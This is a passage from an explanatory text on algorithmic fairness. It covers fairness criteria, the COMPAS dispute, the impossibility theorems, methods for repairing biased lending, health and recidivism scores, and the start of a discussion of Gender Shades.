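In the stricter version, both sides must also equal *s*, so that 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) traces the condition to research on educational tests in the 1960s. Without it, a loan officer has a reason to treat applicants with equal scores differently by group. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that scores that meet the condition can still be used to discriminate. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores satisfy calibration, and the bank can turn away creditworthy Black applicants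 who live in neighbourhoods with many defaults. American banks used to do something similar, known as redlining.

### Conditions on individuals

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012, partly because a system can satisfy a condition on groups while treating particular people absurdly. Their idea is to treat similar people similarly. If *M*(*x*) is the probability that a person with features *x* gets a loan, and *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose of lending, then for every pair of people

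|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a loan. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule because it approves applicants just above it and rejects those just below, so a lender would have to decide borderline cases partly by lottery. Choosing the distance measure *d* is harder. If *d* includes the default rate of an applicant's college, two equally reliable graduates of different colleges count as dissimilar, and the lender may treat them differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the 2012 paper does not say how to measure similarity.

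Counterfactual fairness, from Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, compares a person with herself:

P(*D*[*G*→B] = 1 | *x*, A) = P(*D*[*G*→A] = 1 | *x*, A)

Here *D*[*G*→B] is the decision that a member of group A with features *x* would have received if she had belonged to group B. The calculation takes the same three steps as for counterfactual harm, but changes the group instead of the treatment. If an applicant would have lived in a different neighbourhood had she been white, and the neighbourhood affects her score, the lender has treated her unfairly.

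Counterfactual fairness gives bad results where taking group membership into account would help the people concerned. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, and in data from Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who relied on the score would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men the judge released. Correcting this requires taking sex into account, as Wisconsin does, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Some philosophers also doubt that it makes sense to compare a person with a version of them from another group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about software that favours applicants with mathematics degrees. If part of being a man is being steered towards mathematics by society,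 nobody can change an applicant's sex in the model while keeping everything else about the person the same.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts as a guide to how likely a defendant was to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people screened before trial in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked court and jail records for new arrests within two years. The reporters counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher-risk. Here "positive" means a prediction of crime, so a false positive hurts the defendant, whereas in the loan example it meant a loan to someone who defaults.

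| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk group with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with the figures in the last row, which show that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. This condition is called predictive parity. Other researchers confirmed that COMPAS satisfied calibration by race. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

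ProPublica and Northpointe used the same counts but divided by different totals. For Black defendants, ProPublica calculated the share of those without a new arrest who had been rated higher-risk (805 of 1,795), and Northpointe calculated the share of those rated higher-risk who were arrested again (1,369 of 2,174). A judge who sees a high score needs Northpointe's figure, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

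*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, which ProPublica relied on most.

### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures constrain each other. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* are true cases. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

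1. The score flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* true cases.
2. For each of these, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who are not true cases. With a PPV of 80 per cent, that is one for every four.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the score flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who would not reoffend in the first group (20 per cent) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent).

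| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged true cases | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in error | 10 | 4 |
| People who would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Raising group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent while finding the same number of true cases would mean flagging 16 harmless people rather than 4. Only half of the people flagged in group B would then be true cases, so predictive parity would fail instead.

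In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. By the identity, if COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate would be 27 per cent for white defendants, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. Northpointe therefore could not have removed the whole disparity while keeping predictive parity.

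Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are calibration in the strict sense, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. Let *u* be the average score of true cases in a group and *v* the average for the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, or *p*(1 − *u*) = (1 − *p*)*v*. If *u* and *v* are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of *p* only when *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

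Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, set out the conflicts between each pair of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration. When base rates differ and these conditions apply to the whole range of scores, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of them. Smola and Smola add that no finite checklist can certify fairness, because as long as the groups' data differ at all, some further measure will differ too. That is true, but the further measure may have no moral importance.

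### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a system unfair over a gap of one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which showed that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. In the worked example, if 95 per cent of the people the score flags were true cases instead of 80, the false positive rates would be 4.2 and 1.1 per cent. They would be only three points apart, but the first would still be four times the second, because with equal PPV and FNR the ratio depends only on the base rates. A regulator who looks at the difference between the rates may therefore pass a system that a regulator who looks at their ratio would fail.

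Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed each of the three rates to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations that qualify when base rates differ by less than 20 points, and more when base rates are near 50 per cent. They then took 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets and used a solver to look for a set of people to select that met these limits, with 30 per cent of the selections wrong. For employment in New York, with base rates of 44 per cent for women and 49 per cent for men, such a set existed however many people had to be selected. For results in a Ukrainian school examination in German, with base rates of 27 per cent in rural areas and 9 per cent in towns, no such set existed.

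The solver was given everyone's outcome in advance, information that a lender or court doesn't have. The experiment therefore shows that a fair selection often exists, but it doesn't show that a trained model would find one. This is still a good reason to check whether a second condition can be met before giving up on it.

A more accurate score leaves more room for compromise among the three conditions. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove that, for scores calibrated over the whole population, the weighted total of the violations equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the true cases and its share of everyone else. Halving the squared error therefore halves the total. A small total does not guarantee that each violation is small, because violations in opposite directions cancel. On the COMPAS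 data, methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and they often increased the total as well because they made predictions less accurate.

The theorems also assume yes-or-no outcomes and fixed base rates. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a graded outcome in which an imperfect score satisfies calibration and balance even though the groups' average outcomes differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can achieve this only by making the groups' base rates equal, so the result is of little use to a court deciding about its current defendants.

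When a choice between fairness criteria is unavoidable, it should depend on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads.

### The case against equalising error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. They reject equal error rates as a requirement for fairness. Their threshold depends on the benefits and harms of the decision. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50 per cent.

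The figures in the worked example could come from such a rule. Suppose group A contains 50 people with a risk of 80 per cent and 50 with a risk of 20 per cent, while group B contains 20 people with a risk of 80 per cent and 80 with a risk of 5 per cent. A court that detains everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent gets false positive rates of 20 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B, although everyone it detains poses the same risk. It could equalise the rates at 5 per cent by releasing three quarters of group A's high-risk defendants, or at 20 per cent by also detaining about 13 people in group B whose risk is only 5 per cent.

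Error rates can differ between groups even when a court applies the same standard to everyone, because they average over people far from the threshold and so vary with the mix of risks in each group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The court's treatment of people close to the threshold shows whether the standard is the same.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the effect of equalising false positive rates in Broward County, where 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. If the court starts with a common threshold of 25 per cent, the least harmful way to equalise the rates is to lower the threshold to about 17 per cent for white defendants and raise it to about 31 per cent for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two groups, but its argument requires this order.) The court would then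 detain some white defendants whom it should release, and release some Black defendants whom it should detain. Black communities would suffer much of the harm, because most violent crime happens between people who know each other. Another way to equalise the rates is to make the predictions for Black defendants so poor that they are barely better than chance.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) reaches a related conclusion from an imaginary case. People in two rooms hold coins with known biases, and each person's score is their coin's chance of landing heads. This score could hardly be fairer, but if the rooms contain different mixes of coins, it can violate all the usual statistical conditions except calibration, which Hedden takes to be the only necessary one. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that morally different kinds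 of prediction call for different conditions. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the special status of calibration, which philosophers often describe as making scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. A score can be calibrated for men and women but not for other groups the same people belong to.

The argument for a single threshold assumes that risk is measured accurately, but arrests are a poor proxy for crimes. Where the police arrest Black people more readily, a single threshold on measured risk leads to Black people being detained at a lower actual risk than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less distortion. They also accept that different thresholds may be right if detention harms one group more than another.

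Estimates of risk also depend on what the court or lender knows. In the example, 40 of the 50 people in group A with a risk of 20 per cent would not reoffend, but nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports David Grant's argument that an unfair burden falls on people in this position, such as those from poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan but have difficulty showing that they differ from their neighbours. Better information would help them and also reduce the original problem, since *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that more accurate classifiers show less inframarginality, within a margin.

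A third reply, from *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), is that error rates may matter more to applicants' decisions, while predictive parity matters more to the decision-maker. In the paper's worked example, obeying the law lowers the average chance of detention from 80 to 20 per cent in group A, but from 80 to 5 per cent in group B. People in group A therefore have less incentive to obey the law, which could help to keep their base rate of offending high.

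These replies give a reason to investigate when error rates differ between groups, although they do not re-establish equal error rates as a general requirement. Deborah Hellman similarly holds that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair.

### What a disparity reveals about one person

In the worked example, the court detained ten people in group A and four in group B who would not have reoffended. If release is the default action, detention harmed all fourteen, and the ten have the same complaint as the four. The gap between 20 and 5 per cent does not show that any of the ten would have gone free as a member of group B, because the court detained everyone with a risk of 80 per cent. Group rates cannot establish such a counterfactual claim about a particular person.

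A worse possible explanation for group A's higher false positive rate is that the court used a lower threshold for that group. People in group A whose risk lay between the two thresholds would then be in detention because of their group. An investigator cannot tell from the two groups' false positive rates alone which explanation is right or who those people are.

Equal acceptance rates do not show that a system is fair either. A lender could refuse ten qualified Black applicants out of prejudice and accept ten unqualified ones to keep acceptance rates equal across groups. This would satisfy demographic parity, but the ten qualified applicants would still have been denied loans.

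Whether an error harms anyone also depends on its consequences. A false positive does serious harm if it leads to jail, but may be a benefit if it leads to an offer of support services. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In bail decisions, for example, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a risk-based recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

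## How can an unfair scoring system be repaired?

A lender whose model turns away too many creditworthy people from one group can change the training data (pre-processing), the training process (in-processing), or the step that turns scores into decisions (post-processing). The lender can also predict a different outcome, or train many models and, among those that are accurate enough, keep the one with the smallest disparity.

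### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing leaves every record as it is, but makes some records count for more than others during training. A record from group *g* with label *y* gets the weight

*W*(*g*, *y*) = P(*G* = *g*) × P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*G* = *g*, *Y* = *y*)

The numerator is the share of the data that such records would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share they actually make up.

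In the earlier hiring example, assessors rated 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women as suitable. If ratings had nothing to do with sex, 37.5 people in each group would be rated suitable. Each woman rated suitable therefore gets a weight of 37.5/30 = 1.25, and each man rated suitable gets 37.5/45 = 0.83. For people rated unsuitable, the weights are 62.5/70 = 0.89 for women and 62.5/55 = 1.14 for men. In the weighted data, 37.5 per cent of each sex is rated suitable, so the algorithm is less likely to treat signs of being a woman as signs of being unsuitable.

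The weights do not recover the true share of suitable applicants, which in that example was 50 per cent for both sexes. Twenty of the 70 women with bad ratings were suitable, and reweighing leaves their ratings unchanged. The weights also apply only during training, so a model that reproduced each rating exactly would still select 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women once in use. Reweighing changes predictions only where the algorithm can't fit all the records and has to trade errors on some against errors on others.

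Repairing the data is attractive mainly because it is convenient. The repairs work with any kind of model, as *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) points out, and the engineers who train the model do not have to change anything else.

### Constraining the training

Another approach is to minimise errors while limiting the disparity, for example by requiring every group's selection rate to be within two percentage points of the overall rate. Most training software does not accept such limits, but much of it can give some mistakes more weight than others. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to convert the limit into these weights.

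In ordinary training, refusing someone who would repay costs 1, lending to someone who would default costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. For demographic parity, the reductions method adds a charge for lending to a member of group *g*:

charge(*g*) = λ*g*/*pg* − Σλ

Here *pg* is the group's share of the training data, and the sum runs over all groups. The penalty λ*g* is positive if the model accepts the group too often and negative if it accepts the group too rarely. The procedure is as follows:

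1. Set every λ to zero and train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate. Raise λ for groups above the overall rate and lower it for groups below.
3. Work out the new costs and train another model.
4. Repeat until neither retraining nor a further change in the penalties would improve the result by more than a chosen tolerance.
5. Keep all the models. For each new applicant, pick one of them at random and follow its decision.

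The last step uses a lottery because a mixture of models can often meet the limit with fewer errors than any single model. If there are only two groups, engineers who want to avoid the lottery can instead try a range of penalties and keep one model.

Suppose that groups A and B are of equal size, and λ is 0.1 for A and zero for B. The charge is then 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is *q*, refusing has an expected penalty of *q*, and lending has an expected penalty of 1 − *q* plus the charge. Lending therefore has the lower expected penalty when *q* is above 0.55 for people in A and above 0.45 for people in B. If the model takes the applicant's group as an input, the method amounts to moving each group's cut-off. If it doesn't, training has to approximate this through features that differ between the groups, such as neighbourhood.

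Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final mixture has close to the lowest error possible under the limit. On new data, a group's disparity may exceed the limit by some margin. For most kinds of model, this margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records from that group, so a group with a quarter as many records has a margin about twice as wide. The method can enforce demographic parity or equalised odds, but not calibration or predictive parity, because those conditions group people by the model's own output.

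Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on data about American incomes, reoffending, bar examination results and Dutch occupations, using three quarters of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed practically all of the disparity, but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method. The reductions method did as well as or better than the other methods throughout.

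### A separate threshold for each group

A lender can also leave the model alone and change the cut-offs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe how to find the cheapest cut-offs that satisfy equal opportunity:

1. For each group, use past data to work out what share of the people who would repay score above each possible cut-off.
2. Choose a target share, and find the cut-off that achieves it in each group.
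3. Add up the cost of the resulting errors.
4. Try other targets and keep the cheapest.

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 2 units on a default, so it breaks even when two thirds of borrowers repay. Its scores are calibrated and take only three values.

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
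| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 55 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 100 | 44 |

With one cut-off for everyone, the lender accepts only people who score 0.9. It accepts 54 of the 72 creditworthy people in group A (75 per cent) but only 18 of the 44 in group B (41 per cent). If it lowers group B's cut-off to 0.6, it accepts 33 of the 44, also 75 per cent.

Under the repair, fifteen more people in group B get loans and repay them, and another ten get loans and default. Nothing changes for group A, and the lender's profit falls from 56 to 51 units. Whether group B as a whole gains depends on how much a default harms the borrower, which equal opportunity doesn't take into account. In the earlier example, a loan was worth 10 to someone who repaid it and −20 to someone who didn't. On those figures, the fifteen gain 150 and the ten lose 200, so the repair leaves group B worse off by 50. If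 a default were worth −10 to the borrower instead, the group would be better off by 50.

Group A keeps all its loans only because the lender can make more. If the lender could fund only 80 loans, as before, equal opportunity would require it to move about 13 of them from people in A who score 0.9 to people in B who score 0.6. About 12 of the 13 people in A would have repaid, compared with about 8 of the 13 in B.

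In this example the false positive rates after the repair also happen to be equal, at 21 per cent, so the lender satisfies equalised odds as well. Usually, setting one cut-off for each group cannot equalise both the true and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues instead give a group two cut-offs. The lender accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery in between. Because a lottery can only make predictions worse, every group ends up with predictions as poor as those for the group that the score predicts worst.

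Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule from the credit scores of 301,536 Americans in 2003. They imagined a lender that makes money when at least 82 per cent of borrowers avoid default. With one cut-off for all races, it would earn 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not default would find it much harder than others to get a loan. The lender would earn 92.8 per cent of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent under equalised odds and 69.8 per cent under demographic parity. These figures are a better guide to the order of the costs than to their size, because "default" here meant missing payments on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this definition because it makes the rules easier to tell apart.

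They also argue that equal opportunity improves incentives. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group can normally refuse most of its members at little cost. Under equal opportunity the lender has to accept more of them, including bad risks, so it has a reason to collect better information. This is a fair point, but the lender doesn't bear all the harm of poor prediction, because the ten people in group B who default are harmed too.

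### Simple thresholds against complex methods

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best possible prediction from the available data, applying thresholds to it works nearly as well as any method could under the same fairness condition. Researchers nevertheless published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) checked these claims and found two common mistakes in the comparisons. Researchers compared thresholds that made error rates exactly equal with rival methods that made them only roughly equal, which is easier. They also applied the methods to different underlying models, so a method could win because it started with better scores.

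Cruz and Hardt corrected the first mistake by writing a program that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap in error rates. They corrected the second with a procedure they call unprocessing, which takes a model produced by a fairness method, drops the fairness condition, and chooses each group's cut-off purely for accuracy. The result shows how good the underlying scores are.

Their main experiment used five prediction tasks from American census data, such as income and health insurance coverage, with four racial groups. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions method. On validation data, they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and worked out its cut-offs for every permitted gap. On separate test data, the model with those cut-offs was at least as accurate as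 any of the 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within statistical error. Further tests, including some on medical spending data, brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result.

On three of the five census tasks, a model produced by a fairness method gave the most accurate scores. Such methods can therefore be useful, but as a way to get better scores. They may do better because they use more computing power. The main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

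This is the strongest evidence in the field for choosing the simple method, but it has limits, most of which Cruz and Hardt state. They tested only equal error rates, used tables of data rather than images or text, and did not include reweighing. Their method also requires the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision, which the law may forbid. A lender that cannot do this can still use constrained training.

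Combining repair methods seems to bring little benefit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports experiments that constrained a model's training and then adjusted its outputs. The combination generally performed better than one of the two methods alone but worse than the other.

Less careful use of thresholds gives less reliable results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold program to models in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. The program reduced the gap between groups' selection rates in nine of the 14 cases where it was originally more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it was originally below five points. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, so the number of independent successes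 and failures is somewhat smaller.

All five failures among the large gaps turned into improvements when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Thresholds chosen on training data can miss their target because a model's scores look better on that data than on new people. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data from the start. Narla also found that the program gave different decisions in otherwise identical runs because nobody had fixed the random numbers for its lottery, so a rejected applicant might have been accepted if the lender had run the program again.

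Repair software can also help the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a repair to a vendor-controlled early warning system. The repair program labelled the smallest group as disadvantaged without checking how the model treated it. For domestic and international residency, the program changed 706 predictions, all for the international group. Repeating the process with 20 random seeds gave the same result because the group sizes did not change.

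### The price of parity

In the earlier example of a lender with perfect foresight, the groups' repayment rates differed by 30 points, and demographic parity forced at least 30 errors among 200 applicants. Each point of disparity that the lender removed therefore lowered accuracy by half a point. Real lenders do not have perfect foresight, so moving toward parity costs them little at first, then more as they accept applicants further below the break-even point. A lender that breaks even at a score of two thirds loses an average of 0.05 units on each borrower who scores 0.65, 0.2 units on each one who scores 0.6 and 1.4 units on each one who scores 0.2.

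Approximate equality is often more sensible than exact equality. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing error rates to differ by five percentage points removed the need for a lottery and brought each group's predictions closer to the best available.

How much accuracy a repair appears to sacrifice also depends on what the lender or employer counts as an error. If the hiring model began to select suitable women whom the assessors had rated as unsuitable, its accuracy measured against those ratings would fall, even though the firm would be hiring better people.

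### Predicting something else

When a scoring system is unfair because of the recorded outcome it predicts, the repair is to replace that outcome. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score predicted how much a patient would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need, and did not use race.

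The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination contribute to this difference in cost.

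Adjusting the threshold on the same label would not have solved the problem, because equal opportunity would have given high-cost Black and white patients the same chance of selection but still overlooked people who were ill and had received little care. The researchers instead trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

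| Label | Black patients in the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs in the top 3 per cent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness, so whether the new model is less accurate depends on whether the programme is meant to find the patients with the highest costs or those who are most ill.

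Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a perfect correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups' borderline patients were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No trained model achieved that figure, because the simulation used knowledge of how ill people turned out to be.

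Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This comparison of scores does not show whether anyone's health improved. Recorded illnesses are also an imperfect proxy for health because they omit undiagnosed conditions. Still, changing the label addresses the fault more directly than any threshold or constraint in this section, and the new model did not require data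 on race.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can each misclassify 100 of 1,000 applicants but make their errors on different people. If one refuses 40 creditworthy people in group B and the other refuses 20, the lender can halve that harm without losing accuracy by choosing the second. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models with the same overall accuracy give different predictions for particular people. These differences can arise merely from the random numbers used to start training.

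American law gives firms a reason to look for less discriminatory models. A firm may be able to defend a model with discriminatory effects as a business necessity, but *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that the firm may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes an argument that firms should have to make a reasonable search for such alternatives, instead of leaving the search to the people who sue them.

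A firm could keep retraining forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides one. As the firm trains more models, an algorithm calculates an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. Once that limit is small enough, the firm can stop and show the calculation to a court. The guarantee covers only more retraining of the same kind, so the hospital could have obtained one by retraining its cost model a thousand times without ever trying a different label.

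Experiments by Cruz and Hardt also suggest that retraining alone has a limited effect on disparity. When Cruz and Hardt randomly varied the settings of ordinary learning algorithms, most of the resulting models had high accuracy and high disparity. Separate thresholds could reduce the disparity much more. Other researchers have found that changing such settings can produce a wide range of disparities, so the effect of retraining probably varies from task to task.

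Some of the gain from a search may also vanish on new data, because a lender that picks the best of many models is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points in lending rates, and the lender measures each gap on 1,000 applicants per group. Chance alone would typically move each measurement by about two points. If these errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about five points, and the lender would wrongly conclude that it had halved the disparity. Models tested on the same applicants tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. To guard against it, the lender can measure the chosen model's gap again on applicants whose data were not used to choose the model.

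Searching for a model with a smaller disparity also changes who gets a loan. *Allocation Multiplicity* notes a common complaint that relying on a single model is arbitrary or unfair to people whom another, equally accurate model would have accepted. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity gives the lender a reason for its choice, but the lender will still refuse some of the people an equally accurate model would have accepted.

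### What each repair requires

| Repair | When it requires group membership | What it assumes about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | During training | Differences in labels between groups should not affect predictions, but labels are informative within each group |
| Reductions method | During training | Labels are correct, if the aim is equalised odds; demographic parity does not depend on them, but the count of errors does |
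| Separate thresholds | When setting the thresholds and in every decision | Labels are correct, if the aim is equal opportunity or equalised odds |
| A new label | Only to find the fault and check the repair | Someone has recorded a better proxy |
| Search among models | Only to measure each model's disparity | Labels are good enough to rank models by accuracy |

Many lenders and employers do not record race. They could still change a label, but they would have no direct way to tell whether the change had helped. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs group data for training, though not at the time of the decision, and they left open the problem of training without any group data.

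## What can be done when a system works worse for some groups?

A lender with money for 80 loans cannot approve one applicant without refusing another, but a speech recognition system can transcribe one person correctly without taking anything away from anyone else. When a system of the second kind fails some groups more often, developers can try to serve those groups better or to make error rates equal across groups. These two aims sometimes call for different models.

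### Equal error or the lowest worst error

Let *X* be the input, such as a recording, and *Y* the right answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The expected loss of a model *f* for group *g* is

*R*g(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) | *G* = *g*]

Quality-of-service harm is a gap between these expected losses. One aim is to make *R*g the same for every group. The other, called minimax, is to choose the model with the lowest loss for whichever group it serves worst:

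min over *f* of max over *g* of *R*g(*f*)

Suppose 80 per cent of users belong to group A, and a developer has three models.

| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it favours model 1. Minimax favours model 2. Only model 3 has equal errors, and it is the worst of the three for both groups. Minimax compares models only by the error rate of the worst-off group, so it would rank a model with 8 per cent errors for everyone level with model 2, even though model 2 has a lower error rate for its better-off group.

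Neither aim specifies how large a gap is acceptable. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles in *Measuring What Matters*, and found little guidance on where to set such thresholds. A gap also differs from harm in the counterfactual sense. If the default is no speech recogniser, a person in group B may still be better off with model 1.

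### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known study of such a gap is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist determined the skin types. The services mislabelled between 6 and 12 per cent of faces overall, but almost no lighter-skinned men and up to a third of darker-skinned women.

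The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the result, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately. These were similar to one another in quality and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's system made errors only on the darker-skinned women in this group.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same companies in August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

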